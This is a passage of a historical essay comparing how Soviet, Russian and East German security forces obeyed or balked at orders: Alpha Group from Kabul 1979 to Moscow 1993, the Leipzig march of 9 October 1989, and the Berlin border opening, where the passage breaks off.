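One deputy, Anatoly Shabad, asked whether the regulations could require soldiers to carry out every order except a plainly criminal one. Kobets replied that if each soldier could judge whether an order was criminal, no army would ever take a strongpoint. As a hypothetical example, he described a commander on the night of 20 August ordering the defenders to make a sortie from the White House that killed 300 or 400 people. That order could be called criminal, he said, but if the commander had held back and the White House had fallen, that might have been the crime. He admitted that he had no definite answer. Shaposhnikov said that the ministry had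 repeatedly considered such a clause and rejected it because everyone would interpret it as he liked. The new regulations instead made a commander answerable for the legality of his orders, and subordinates still had to carry them out "unswervingly, accurately, and in time".

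## The same unit under other orders: Kabul 1979, Vilnius 1991 and Moscow 1993

Alpha held back in August 1991, but its men had stormed a foreign ruler's palace in Kabul in 1979 and, seven months before the coup, a television tower in Vilnius surrounded by unarmed people. In October 1993 Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, ordered the unit into the White House, which it had not attacked for the plotters in 1991. Its officers balked again, then went in. The unit's training and traditions were roughly the same each time, so something else probably explains why it acted differently.

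Some of the people were the same too. Karpukhin, who commanded Alpha in August 1991, had led one of its assault teams in Kabul. Gennady Zaitsev commanded the unit in 1979, though he was in hospital when it went to Kabul, and again in October 1993.

### Kabul, December 1979

Hafizullah Amin, the communist ruler of Afghanistan, had overthrown and killed his predecessor that autumn. Soviet leaders suspected him of turning towards the United States. According to the National Security Archive, a small group of top officials around Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, decided to intervene. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, argued several times against sending troops, once in front of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov told Ogarkov his job was to follow orders, and Ogarkov had the directive drafted.

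Amin had been asking for Soviet troops and thought they were coming to protect him, so a Soviet battalion of 520 men in Afghan uniform joined the guard around his palace, Taj-Bek. For the assault, the planners added 80 paratroopers, 24 men from Alpha and 24 from another KGB group, Zenit. About 2,500 Afghan soldiers guarded the palace.

On 24 December Colonel Vasily Kolesnik, who commanded the operation, learned that his superiors had approved his plan. None of the Soviet leaders in Kabul had signed it when they told him to act. That night he had to cable the plan up the chain of command, signed by himself and the chief military adviser in Kabul. The attackers received no written order and went into battle on spoken ones.

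Karpukhin later recalled that many of his comrades called the plan crazy, expected everyone to die and wanted to talk their commanders out of it. Nobody refused, and he said the men had no alternative once the leaders had decided. Their doubts concerned their own survival and the competence of the planners, and they do not seem to have discussed whether the Soviet Union should kill an allied head of state.

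On 27 December KGB agents poisoned Amin's lunch, and Soviet doctors who knew nothing of the plan revived him. The assault began at 7.15 that evening, and Amin was dead within an hour. Alpha lost two men. The attackers faced armed guards and no crowd, although ministers had brought their families to the lunch and some civilians were still in the building.

The Soviet government denied any part in Amin's death and credited it to Afghan communists. For years the participants could not talk about the operation. The state rewarded them generously in private, and Karpukhin became a Hero of the Soviet Union, the country's highest honour. The government had therefore disowned an Alpha operation long before Vilnius, and the denial had not harmed the men who carried it out.

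### Vilnius, January 1991

Lithuania's legislature declared independence from the Soviet Union on 11 March 1990. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL recounts that Moscow first tried political and economic pressure, then flew in special KGB units to join the troops already stationed in Vilnius. On 10 January 1991 Gorbachev sent the Lithuanians an ultimatum. Three nights later soldiers stormed the television tower and the broadcasting centre, with Mikhail Golovatov commanding Alpha's squad.

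Several thousand people surrounded the buildings, according to Babel's *35 years ago in Vilnius, Soviet troops killed and crushed protesters*. The soldiers pushed them back with tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and used explosive charges and live ammunition. Fourteen civilians died and hundreds were injured. One Alpha officer died, apparently from his own side's fire. The crowd was much smaller than the one around the White House that August.

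No published document settles who ordered the assault. The military commanders in Vilnius said at the time that they were acting on Gorbachev's orders. Gorbachev made no comment that day, and his interior minister, Pugo, went on television to blame the Lithuanian leadership for the deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who Ordered the Assault?* In the following days, Gorbachev claimed that the situation was unclear and would not condemn the hardliners. His aide and interpreter Pavel Palazhchenko later told The Independent he was certain that Gorbachev had not known of the operation, and attributed Gorbachev's odd behaviour to shock. Robert Povilaitis, whose father died at the tower, points to the ultimatum as evidence against Gorbachev.

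Years later, Golovatov's lawyer read his statement to a Lithuanian court. "We were here in 1991 by direct order from our president," he said, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Ex-KGB officer tells court they were in Vilnius in 1991*. He also denied using force against civilians. Prosecutors were asking for a life sentence, so he had a strong motive to place the decision as high as he could, but his statement agrees with what the commanders said on the day, when none of them was on trial.

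It is fair, if slightly loose, to say that Moscow disowned Alpha after Vilnius. Gorbachev did not blame the soldiers, but he never said that the order was his, and Pugo defended the operation without saying who had launched it. There is no sign that Moscow punished anyone in Alpha. On 10 July 1991 the newspaper Literaturnaya Gazeta printed the first report of the unit's part in the killings, so Alpha's officers had been publicly associated with Vilnius for less than six weeks when the August coup began.

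The legal danger came much later. Lithuania charged more than 60 people and tried most of them in their absence. Austrian police detained Golovatov at Vienna airport in July 2011 on a Lithuanian warrant, but Austria released him within 24 hours, saying it had too little information to hand him over. These later events can't explain how anyone behaved in 1991, though officers could have guessed that something like them might happen.

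### Moscow, October 1993

On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, which he had no legal power to do. Vice President Alexander Rutskoi and the speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, held out in the White House with armed supporters. Grachev was now defence minister and had promised Yeltsin his support, but the next day the ministry's leaders resolved unanimously to stay neutral. In *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, Brusstar and Jones cite a survey of city residents from that week in which 62 per cent wanted the army to keep out of the conflict, as did 80 per cent of the servicemen in the sample.

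On 3 October demonstrators on the parliament's side broke through the police lines, stormed the mayor's office and attacked the Ostankino television centre. Yeltsin went to the Defence Ministry in the middle of the night to press his generals to act. He later described them as grim and without ideas until a captain from his own guard proposed an assault with ten tanks.

Grachev gives his account in an interview reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*. He says he told Yeltsin, "Give me a written order, and I am ready to execute it." Yeltsin was furious and promised one, but it never came. At about 5 a.m. Yeltsin telephoned, and Grachev acted on the spoken order. Grachev dates the visit to 3 October, but the attacks he mentions put it early on the 4th. His demand for a written order therefore delayed him by a couple of hours at most. He may have made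 it mainly to establish in front of witnesses that Yeltsin was responsible.

At about the same hour, Yeltsin met some thirty officers of Alpha and its sister unit Vympel, which the KGB had created for sabotage and other special operations. Both units now belonged to the Main Guard Directorate, the service that protected Russia's leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Regime Hung by Thread, Yeltsin Says of Revolt* (1994) gives his account of the meeting from his memoirs. He asked whether they were prepared to carry out the president's orders and met "a terrible, inexplicable silence". When he asked whether they were refusing, they were silent again. He walked out, calling over his shoulder that they must obey.

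Both units advanced to within about 500 yards of the White House and stopped. Yeltsin says that Alpha moved only after a sniper killed one of its officers, and he calls that shot the turning point. The officer, Junior Lieutenant Gennady Sergeyev, had climbed out of his vehicle to help a wounded soldier. Nobody has identified the sniper, but Sergeyev's comrade Yuri Torshin was sure that the shot came from a building held by government troops, according to Safar Publishing's *Alpha and Vympel special groups in assault of the White House*, a blog post that draws on interviews with participants.

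According to the blog, Alpha entered the building without shooting. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Keleksayev approached the entrance with a white flag made of bandages and wire. He told about 400 people in a dark hall that his unit had orders to take the building but had not come to fight them. They agreed to surrender, and Alpha and Vympel disarmed them and formed a cordon to get them out safely. A second team went in through an unguarded emergency exit and persuaded a group of Soviet army veterans to give up. These are the officers' own recollections and they flatter the unit, but Yeltsin's account of the silence, which reflects badly on him, supports their claim that they were reluctant.

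In the terms used for August 1991, this was stalling. The officers never told Yeltsin that they would refuse the order, and they eventually carried it out, though not in the way he had asked. Their reluctance probably saved lives inside the building, but it did not prevent the killing, because Yeltsin had other troops. By Grachev's account, a tank fired six inert shells at the upper windows, and then the 119th Airborne Regiment broke down the doors and fought its way in. He lost nine men and said of the defenders his troops killed that "nobody counted". The Los Angeles Times gives 147 deaths over the two days, while The Moscow Times' *Black October Revisited (Photo Essay)* (2013) counts at least 187 for the whole standoff. The photo essay also places Alpha men among the defenders of Ostankino on 3 October. If it is right, some of the unit had already taken up arms for Yeltsin and balked only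 at attacking the parliament.

Very few soldiers went over to the parliament. Brusstar and Jones, relying partly on Grachev, report about two dozen individual officers and two small groups. A colonel near Podolsk set out with eighteen subordinates, and a junior officer in Noginsk loaded eighteen conscripts into a truck. The authorities stopped both groups on the way.

### What happened to the units that balked

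Yeltsin publicly thanked Alpha after August 1991, but in October 1993 its officers let him down. His government then moved both units to the Interior Ministry, which the blog describes as a punishment for insubordination. A posting to the police ministry was a clear demotion for elite officers of the former KGB. But Sergeyev was posthumously made a Hero of Russia, and four other men received the Order for Personal Courage.

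Vympel fared worse, with two-thirds of its members resigning over the transfer, according to the blog. No other account confirms the figure, but it suggests that a large part of the unit left. If so, Yeltsin's government drove out many officers of the kind who had stood silent in front of him, whether or not it meant to. In 1995 Alpha moved to the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor. What remained of Vympel also served there, protecting strategic sites.

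| Case | Who gave the order, and how | Target and crowd | What Alpha did | Did superiors own the order? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, December 1979 | Soviet leadership; spoken | Foreign ruler with about 2,500 guards; no crowd | Attacked | Not in public | Medals |
| Vilnius, January 1991 | Disputed; the squad's commander says Gorbachev | Television buildings; several thousand unarmed people | Attacked | No | No known punishment by Moscow; Lithuanian charges later |
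| Moscow, August 1991 | KGB leadership; spoken task, probably no final order | Yeltsin and his government; tens of thousands of people | Balked | Never tested | Yeltsin's thanks; transfer out of the KGB |
| Moscow, October 1993 | Yeltsin; spoken, in person | Parliament with armed defenders; no human shield on that scale | Balked, then negotiated a surrender | Yes | Transfer to the Interior Ministry; a few medals |

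### Did Vilnius teach officers to ask for paper?

One possible explanation is that Alpha's officers insisted on written orders in August 1991 because they had taken part in killing civilians in January and then watched Gorbachev avoid saying that he had ordered it.

The evidence for the last step is missing. Witnesses to August 1991 describe Alpha's officers talking about legality and bloodshed, but none describes an Alpha officer asking for a written order. The complaints about the lack of written orders come from the army and, like Lebed's, predate Vilnius. An unsigned article on the hobby site Weapons and Warfare likewise attributes Grachev's demand for a written order in 1993 to the "Tbilisi syndrome". Alpha had attacked in Kabul without a written order, so the lack of one had not always stopped it.

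A weaker version is more plausible. Vilnius may have taught Alpha's officers that if an operation killed civilians, nobody above them would admit to ordering it. That would make them more reluctant to carry out any doubtful order, written or not. The timing fits, since the July newspaper report had just made their part public. But this is an inference from the sequence of events, and no Alpha officer is known to have said at the time that Vilnius was his reason.

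October 1993 is evidence against fear of disavowal as the main cause of refusal. Yeltsin came in person and asked the officers to obey his own order, which he could hardly have denied later, yet they said nothing. One could reply that a president's word gives little protection if he may be out of office by evening, and Yeltsin admits that his government "hung by a thread" that night. In that case the officers were worried about who would win rather than about being disowned.

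### What the four cases can settle

Alpha's training and traditions cannot have determined in advance whether it would obey, because the same unit attacked in Kabul and Vilnius but balked in Moscow in August 1991 and October 1993. The size of the crowd cannot be the whole explanation either, since the unit attacked through several thousand people in Vilnius and balked in October 1993 without a crowd like that of August 1991 in its way.

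Beyond that, the possible explanations are hard to separate. Alpha attacked twice, both times outside Russia and before its exposure over Vilnius. When it balked, in 1991 and 1993, it was in Moscow, facing fellow Russians while two rival authorities each claimed to be the lawful government. Explanations based on Vilnius, nationality or a divided government all predict these four results. Telling them apart would require a case such as an order after 1991 to attack a crowd of non-Russians under a president whose authority nobody questioned.

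The article on Weapons and Warfare cites a survey in which 51 per cent of Russian officers said that they would have disobeyed an order to storm the White House in October 1993. Most of them had presumably never been near Vilnius, so the survey is slight evidence that Alpha could have balked without any special lesson from there. But the officers risked nothing by saying in a questionnaire that they would disobey, and most of those whom Yeltsin actually ordered into Moscow went, some of them under protest.

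The four cases are also not independent, because some of the officers served in more than one and remembered the earlier ones. The cases provide little evidence about whether the unit would refuse to attack through an unarmed crowd. In August 1991 the final order to attack probably never came, and in October 1993 Alpha was able to talk its way into the building. Vilnius was the only case in which the unit had to carry out an assault with an unarmed crowd in the way, and it went ahead.

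## Leipzig, 9 October 1989: what the archives show about orders and restraint

Historians know about Alpha Group mostly from what officers said afterwards. For Leipzig they also have many of the orders, as well as police reports written on the night of 9 October, before anyone knew how the autumn would end. The security forces had instructions to break up that day's march, but their commanders gave up the attempt about twenty minutes after it set off.

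The record has one large gap, the missing minutes of the district command (Bezirkseinsatzleitung) from 18 September to 27 November. This committee of local party and security chiefs met almost daily around 9 October, and accounts of what its members said to each other come from later interviews. Two detailed reconstructions are by the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (roughly, "Police methods can no longer deal with this"), and by Thomas Ahbe, who introduced a volume on the public debates of that autumn for the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education.

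### Force in the weeks before

On Monday 25 September about 5,000 people walked from the Church of St Nicholas along Leipzig's ring road, and the police let them pass. Afterwards Mielke and Helmut Hackenberg, the acting first secretary of the SED in the Leipzig district, concluded that only massive use of police equipment would break up such crowds. Mielke listed water cannon, truncheons and arrests. Colonel Holm Fritzsche, the city's police chief, was more hesitant. He wrote that the police might now have to disperse a crowd by force, though the political effects would be complicated, and he asked for riot police from four other cities to stand by.

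The following Monday, 2 October, police and combat groups blocked the ring road in front of a march of between 8,000 and 20,000 people. The marchers shouted "Shame on you!", sat down on the asphalt and later broke through the line. That evening a second crowd formed near St Thomas's Church. By then the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, had authorised helmets, shields, truncheons and dogs, and the police also used water cannon. Protesters threw paving stones and set cars on fire. People on both sides were injured, and the police arrested 20 people.

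A conscript in the riot police later described clearing the square. His superiors had told him to expect rowdies and "asocial elements", but he saw ordinary people of all ages, including a woman in shock who stood crying with shopping bags full of toys. He had tears in his eyes too, but he still took part in the clearance.

Clashes began in Dresden on 3 October, after the government closed the border to Czechoslovakia. The Stasi Mediathek, an online collection of the secret police's records, reports more than 1,300 arrests there and violence on both sides. The army deployed 24 companies of about a hundred men each, with orders not to use firearms. But some units had assembled so hurriedly that they did not exchange their guns for truncheons until the morning of 5 October. On 8 October, the day before the Leipzig march, churchmen arranged talks and the confrontation ended peacefully.

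The Stasi and the police arrested about 1,200 demonstrators around the anniversary on 7 October, according to the Stasi Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen bei der Aktion "Jubiläum 40"*. Prosecutors later collected hundreds of statements about the beatings in East Berlin that day from policemen, Stasi officers, demonstrators and passers-by. Bästlein (2009) describes these files, which also contain charges and verdicts against some of the men responsible. In Plauen, a smaller town in the south, 10,000 people demonstrated for the freedom to travel, according to the Saxon parliament.

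There was violence in Leipzig too that Saturday. The crowd was smaller than on 2 October, but the police arrived in riot gear, with two water cannon and their dogs already unmuzzled. They arrested 210 people and held them in horse stables at an agricultural fairground. Ahbe thinks the fear the police had felt on 2 October had turned into aggression. If he is right, frightened police were at least as likely to attack as to hold back.

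### What Berlin ordered

By then, Honecker had been demanding firmness for more than two weeks. The Soviet ambassador, Vyacheslav Kochemasov, recalled him saying that one should throw demonstrators on to lorries without much fuss, "and that's that".

| Date | Who gave the instruction | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Honecker, to the district party secretaries | Stifle "hostile actions" at birth and allow them no mass following |
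| 26 September | Honecker, as head of the National Defence Council (Order 8/89) | Prevent hostile actions "offensively" |
| 6 October | Dickel and his chief of staff | Carry out the Leipzig police plan, which allowed no gatherings on 9 October |
| 8 October | Honecker, to the district party secretaries | Stop further "riots" "from the outset" and convene the district commands at once |
| 8 October | Dickel, to the district police | Prevent or end any joint appearance by hostile groups through timely action |
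| 8 October | Mielke, to all Stasi units | Stand at full readiness, keep reserves for "offensive measures" and carry service weapons at all times |
| 9 October, 6:35 p.m. | Dickel, to the Leipzig police chief | Go over to self-protection |
| 9 October, straight afterwards | Hackenberg, to the forces in Leipzig | Take no "active" measures unless the crowd turns hostile |

The instruction that riots "are to be prevented from the start" comes from Honecker's telex of 8 October, as Hertle's account and the Stasi Mediathek's archival description, *Fernschreiben des Generalsekretärs Honecker an die SED-Bezirksleitungen*, both show. Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, attributes it to Order 8/89, which popular histories often treat as the order for Leipzig. Honecker issued Order 8/89 with the anniversary in mind, to keep protests from damaging the state's reputation while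 foreign guests were in the country. The Leipzig command still considered the order binding on 9 October and discussed that morning how to carry it out. The passages that historians quote from the two documents do not mention firing on crowds.

Mielke's instruction came closest to preparing for a wider crackdown. According to the Stasi Mediathek's *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen*, he told his officers to prepare to arrest at short notice people the Stasi was already investigating.

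That same Sunday he had held a two-hour meeting in his office that suggested the opposite. Egon Krenz, the party secretary responsible for security, attended with Dickel and several of their deputies. They met to review the anniversary, including the beatings in Berlin, which they thought had got out of hand. On the way in, a colleague had reportedly told Krenz that what happened had not been necessary. Krenz hinted at changes in the party leadership and said that the security services would have to protect them. Honecker knew nothing of the meeting and later called it a conspiracy.

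Nobody took minutes of the meeting in Mielke's office, and the participants' memories of it differ in emphasis. But the orders sent that day, some of them from men who had attended, showed no new restraint. Nothing in Mielke's telex, which reached Leipzig at 4:28 p.m., would have led a local commander to suspect that his minister thought Saturday's violence excessive.

### The plan for Monday

Major General Gerhard Straßenburg, who headed the district police, had written the plan by 6 October, before Honecker's telex. The first aim was to stop a march from forming. If that failed, the police were to split the march, surround or disperse the parts and arrest the "ringleaders". Between Karl-Marx-Platz and the main railway station, several riot-police companies would attack the front of the march with truncheons and, with armoured vehicles behind them, push people into the side streets. Six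 lorries with clearing grids, two water cannon and two fire tankers would wait at the station. The tankers carried dyed water so that the police could recognise people who ran away.

The planners expected up to 50,000 demonstrators and set aside room for 760 detainees, so they were relying on fear to disperse nearly everyone else.

Hertle puts the total force at about 8,000, counting police, Interior Ministry reserves, Stasi units, combat groups and army companies. The bpb volume lists 3,100 policemen and eight militia companies, with another 1,500 soldiers in reserve around the city. BBC's *East Germany 1989* gives about 6,000 armed police and plain-clothes Stasi men. The figures probably differ because each author includes different services. The party also assigned 5,000 loyalists to argue with demonstrators and occupy the space they needed. In *Leipziger Protokoll*, the writer Reinhard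 Bernhof quotes a coded telex about this scheme from the district leadership to Krenz, so Krenz knew at least part of the plans for Leipzig.

The district command met at 7:30 on Monday morning and adopted the plan, although two of its members had doubts. Major General Günther Diederich of the army said that his companies were poorly prepared for violence against the population and hardly knew how to use a truncheon. Manfred Hummitzsch, the local Stasi chief, thought that neither firearms nor any other police equipment could now push the demonstrations back, whatever the central orders required.

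Hummitzsch later said that he had also forbidden his officers on the street to carry weapons, against Mielke's instruction. If true, this was one of the clearest acts of disobedience in the whole affair. But he is the only witness to it, and as a former Stasi general he had good reason to remember it that way.

### The threat to shoot

On 6 October the Leipziger Volkszeitung, the party's local newspaper, printed a letter from the commander of the combat-group company "Hans Geiffert". He wrote that his men were ready to end the "counter-revolutionary actions" for good, "if need be, with weapon in hand". According to *9 October in Leipzig*, the party had commissioned the letter. On Monday 9 October, employers sent staff home from the centre early, and parents had to collect their children from nursery by 3 p.m. Pupils heard that something terrible might happen in town.

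Party members also spread vague reports of an order to shoot. Historians have found no such order, and the plan did not depend on gunfire. Guards did have live ammunition to defend buildings, because officials feared that a crowd would storm them and lynch the people inside, as had happened in Budapest in 1956. The sentries outside the police building on the ring road had submachine guns with 90 rounds each, and the police had set up three machine-gun positions behind sandbags on the fifth floor.

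The role of three companies of paratroopers is harder to explain. Honecker had ordered them to a barracks in Leipzig to retake any buildings that demonstrators occupied and to "clear up the situation". Straßenburg's plan did not include them, and historians disagree on whether they arrived before 9 October or only for the next Monday's march. The BBC and Schneider both report the rumours of extra hospital beds and blood supplies as fact, but Ahbe found that historians could not say whether this was preparation or intimidation.

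The neighbouring district of Halle did issue a written ban on firearms at demonstrations, according to Archivportal-D's catalogue entry for *Befehl 2/89 des Vorsitzenden der Bezirkseinsatzleitung Halle*. The entry gives the date only as 1989, so the ban may have come after 9 October.

Even without an order to shoot, the plan would have been dangerous to carry out, and someone could easily have opened fire. It called for truncheon charges and armoured vehicles against a crowd of tens of thousands in narrow streets, with armed and frightened guards at several buildings.

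### The evening of 9 October

Bernd-Lutz Lange, a well-known cabaret performer, telephoned Roland Wötzel, a secretary of the district party leadership, on Sunday evening, and they agreed to try something the next day. In September, Wötzel had pulled out of a public debate they were planning, out of party discipline. On Monday afternoon they met at the home of Kurt Masur, the conductor of the Gewandhaus orchestra, with the theologian Peter Zimmermann and two more party secretaries, Kurt Meyer and Jochen Pommert. In a documentary interview reproduced by the Berlin film institute Arsenal (1990), Zimmermann said that the situation had escalated from one Monday to the next, and he mentioned the commander's letter.

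The "Leipzig Six" promised to use their influence for a dialogue with the government and urgently asked everyone to stay calm. Clergy read the appeal in four churches, and the city's loudspeakers carried it around 6 p.m. The three party men among the six had not cleared it with Berlin, according to Bierbach's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* (2019).

At the Interior Ministry in Berlin, officials were watching Leipzig's city centre live on television, without sound. One of them recalled that within a quarter of an hour there were tens of thousands of people, "who came from every corner". The crowd of more than 70,000 began to move between 6:15 and 6:30 p.m.

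At 6:35 Straßenburg asked Dickel for a decision, and Dickel agreed that the police should protect themselves instead of attacking. Colonel General Karl-Heinz Wagner, the ministry's chief of staff, said afterwards that the police could not have pushed such a large crowd off the ring road, although they had rehearsed doing so only the day before. Hackenberg then ordered the forces to take no active measures against the marchers unless they committed hostile acts or attacked men or buildings, and the marchers attacked nobody.

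Hackenberg telephoned Krenz to ask whether the police should break up the march at the station as planned. By the time Krenz rang back, the march had passed the station. Wötzel said that the demonstration had "already run its course".

In his report to Dickel that night, Straßenburg called the march a "closed movement" that had developed slowly, and avoided the word "demonstration". He promised to explain to his men why the political decision to stay calm had been necessary.

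### Who called off the operation

According to *9 October in Leipzig*, the forces withdrew without orders from Berlin to intervene, and Bierbach also writes that the leadership did not order them to act. Other accounts credit local officials with calling the attack off. The documents indicate that Berlin had already ordered the police to prevent the march and that the Interior Ministry had approved the means. Straßenburg asked to cancel the operation, Dickel agreed from Berlin, and Hackenberg passed on the same decision for the party. Neither Honecker nor Krenz gave a new order to go ahead that evening.

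It is unclear who decided first. Schneider dates the retreat to about 6:25, ten minutes before Dickel's decision. If some units had already pulled back, Dickel was approving a retreat that had already begun. But Schneider's time is approximate, and a ten-minute gap is too small to settle the question.

Straßenburg acted as a loyal officer would. Without refusing his order, he asked his superior to change it because he thought he could no longer carry it out. Hackenberg came closer to defection. As acting first secretary he had formal responsibility for using force in Leipzig, and Honecker had told him in writing the day before to stop further riots from the outset. He accepted the plan in the morning, questioned it at the decisive moment and let it lapse while he waited for an answer. This fits the definition of stalling, although Dickel's decision had given him some cover.

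### Krenz's claim

Krenz's supporters said he had prevented the attack. In November 1989 Manfred Gerlach, who led a party allied with the SED, told West German television that Honecker had wanted to send the army to Leipzig and that Krenz had used his authority as security secretary to block him. The Los Angeles Times reported the interview in *Honecker Plans to Use Army in Crisis Told*. Krenz was in power by then and trying to present himself as a reformer, so the story was useful to him. In June he had praised China's suppression of the Beijing protests, which made him an unlikely defender of demonstrators.

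The Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* reports that Masur objected that Krenz had given his instructions only after the march began, and that Communist officials confirmed this. Hackenberg's telephone call is even stronger evidence, because he would have had no need to ask Krenz whether to attack if Krenz had already forbidden it. Gerlach's story about the army is also doubtful, because army companies were on standby around the city that day and the paratroopers came on Honecker's orders.

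Krenz may still deserve a little credit. He had attended the meeting that disapproved of Saturday's beatings, and when Hackenberg rang he did not order the police to go ahead, as a harder man might have. But his late reply fell far short of the intervention his supporters described.

### The size and conduct of the crowd

Hertle concludes that the unexpected number of people broke the commanders' will to act. Schneider also considers the crowd decisive and thinks the Leipzig Six helped, but mattered less than people first assumed. The sequence of events supports both accounts. Straßenburg asked for new instructions after the crowd had filled the ring road, and Wagner gave its size as the reason. In the previous two weeks, the police had used force in Leipzig against much smaller crowds.

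The size of the crowd does not fully explain why the police held back. Planners had expected 50,000 people and thought that number manageable, at least on paper, and the march was about 40 per cent larger. How quickly the crowd formed and how it behaved also mattered. Superiors had told riot policemen that morning that a peaceful outcome was unlikely. Local opposition groups had printed 30,000 leaflets against violence the day before, and activists from New Forum, the largest new opposition group, asked people to protect the police from attack. Hackenberg's order would have lapsed if demonstrators had attacked the police or a building. On 2 October, the evening had ended with stone-throwing and burning cars.

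Economists have since used the growth of the Monday marches to model how protesters decide whether to turn out. The commanders in Leipzig also drew conclusions from the turnout. They had told the whole city to stay at home and threatened bloodshed, but 70,000 people came anyway, so the commanders could hardly expect a truncheon charge at the front of the march to scare the rest away.

### The Soviet garrison

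Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, and in October 1989 many people wondered whether they would do so again. The Soviet garrison stayed in its barracks. Gorbachev had met Honecker for three hours on 7 October and said afterwards that East Germany's problems would be solved in East Berlin, not Moscow. Straßenburg's plan used only East German forces.

Soviet restraint was probably necessary for what followed, since a Soviet intervention would have made the conduct of the Leipzig police irrelevant. It does not explain why the police gave up on 9 October, because they had attacked crowds on 2 and 7 October, when Soviet troops were just as passive. Hertle reconstructs the evening without mentioning the Soviet garrison. Its passivity may have made commanders more cautious, since they could not count on Soviet help if they lost control of the city, but this is a guess, though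 a reasonable one.

The Soviet soldiers did not defect either, since Moscow did not ask them to act.

In August 1989, East Germany's army and Interior Ministry began secret preparations for special companies to reinforce the police. At times between 4 October and 11 November there were as many as 183 of these companies. Leipzig had 27, intended to guard places such as the station and the main post office. The companies consisted of officers and of cadets from the officer and NCO schools, possibly because the leadership trusted ordinary conscripts less. Klein, in *Die nationale Volksarmee der DDR in der friedlichen Revolution im Herbst 1989*, argues that the army had only an external role and that nobody in it turned weapons on the people. The documents on the special companies are hard to reconcile with the first claim.

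### Militiamen who stayed at home

The best figures on individual refusals come from the combat groups. Of the units called out on 9 October, only one battalion appeared at full strength. In five companies, between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of the men turned up. Hertle writes that half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides, by which he presumably means that some joined the crowd as individuals. There is no sign that a whole unit joined the protesters.

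Low attendance in the combat groups was not new, though it contrasts sharply with the letter of 6 October. When the party called them out in August 1961 to seal the border in Berlin, only about a third of the members came. *Vom Mythos einer kämpferischen Klasse* (Siebeneichner 2008) describes a force that people joined for bonuses, an extra pension or exemption from reserve duty. About a third of the members did not belong to the SED, and they had to hand in their weapons after every exercise. East Germans joked about the groups' timidity. Some of the men missing in Leipzig may therefore have been absent for the usual reasons, such as work, family or lack of interest.

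Other evidence points to political or moral objections. Early in 1989 many militiamen protested against training for street fighting, and the authorities dropped the programme. The Stasi recorded that the men who had blocked the ring road on 2 October said they had seen a "disciplined march-past", not the rowdies they had been told to expect, and that nobody had bothered them. A Stasi report dated 23 October analysed why so many militia members across the country had resigned or refused to serve during the anniversary operation. According to the Stasi Mediathek, they did not want to act "against colleagues". Militiamen who beat demonstrators would have had to face them in the factory afterwards.

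The absence of combat group members probably did not decide the outcome that evening, because Straßenburg had assigned the truncheon charge to the riot police and the combat groups supplied fewer than a thousand men even on paper. But it showed local commanders that they could not rely on the combat groups, which had been founded to defend the party against an uprising, to turn up.

### Policemen who served with misgivings

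No comparable numbers exist for the police, but superiors regularly ordered conscripts to write down their views on current events. The conscript who had wept on 2 October said that he and others had written in favour of letting people demonstrate. Lieutenant Colonel Schröder, who commanded one of the riot-police units stationed in Leipzig, reported that his men had shown great readiness despite fearing for their lives, but strongly disliked these operations. Most thought they might manage to break up the illegal gatherings but could not solve political problems.

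On 10 October the political department of the Leipzig police reported that one view, which Hertle used as his title, prevailed in the ranks "more than ever". The policemen who held it had not disobeyed anyone, and their orders on the night of the march were to protect themselves.

Nobody can know how many riot police would have charged if Dickel had told Straßenburg to go ahead. They had charged on 2 October, some of them in distress, and again on 7 October, more violently. The best guess is that most would have obeyed again, at least until the first people died.

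## The Berlin border crossings, 9 November 1989: interviews, Stasi files and later trials

On 9 October the Leipzig police chief asked Berlin to change his orders, and the minister agreed. On 9 November Harald Jäger, the senior Stasi officer on duty at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, telephoned his superiors about 30 times and got almost nothing useful from them. At about 11:30 p.m. he told them he was ending the controls, and his men raised the barrier.

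Jäger was an unlikely person to defy orders. He was born in 1943, followed his father into the border police at 18 and helped guard the Wall while workers were still building it. He had worked in passport control at Bornholmer Strasse since 1964 and had become a lieutenant colonel and deputy head of the unit. The fullest English account of his night comes from the historian Mary Elise Sarotte, who used interviews with him, surviving Stasi papers and television footage. Sarotte (2018), in *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, writes that he had not disobeyed an order in nearly three decades.

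### A travel rule released too early

That morning four officers from the Stasi and the Interior Ministry had drafted new travel rules. Hertle explains in *The Fall of the Wall* that East Germans would still have had to apply for a visa under these rules, and only the four million who held passports could get one. Everyone else would have had to wait at least another four weeks for a passport. The officers embargoed the news until 4 a.m. on 10 November to give the border posts the night to prepare.

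Krenz seems to have cancelled the embargo without noticing. He gave the text to Günter Schabowski, a Politburo member who was acting as party spokesman that day and had missed the discussions about it. Schabowski read out the rules on live television just before 7 p.m. When journalists asked when the rules took effect, he looked at his papers and answered, "Immediately, without delay!" West German news programmes then reported that the border was open.

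Jäger was eating supper in front of a television at the crossing. He shouted "Bullshit!" at the screen and rang Colonel Rudi Ziegenhorn, the superior on duty at the Stasi's operational headquarters. Ziegenhorn said nothing had changed and told him to send away anyone without the right papers. Ziegenhorn was correct, since the new rules were not yet in force, but the people arriving at the barrier had heard a Politburo member announce that they were.

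Nobody more senior was available to settle the matter. The party's Central Committee had extended its meeting until 8:45 p.m., and only deputies, or their deputies, were answering the telephones.

### From fifty people to twenty thousand

By 7:30 p.m., 50 to 100 people were standing in front of the crossing, according to *Bornholmer Straße*, a page by Orte der Einheit on the sites of German unification. An hour later there were hundreds, and by about 9 p.m. the crowd had blocked the access road. Jäger told Paterson (2014), in *Fall of the Berlin Wall*, that Ziegenhorn said during one of the calls, "I have no order from above for you."

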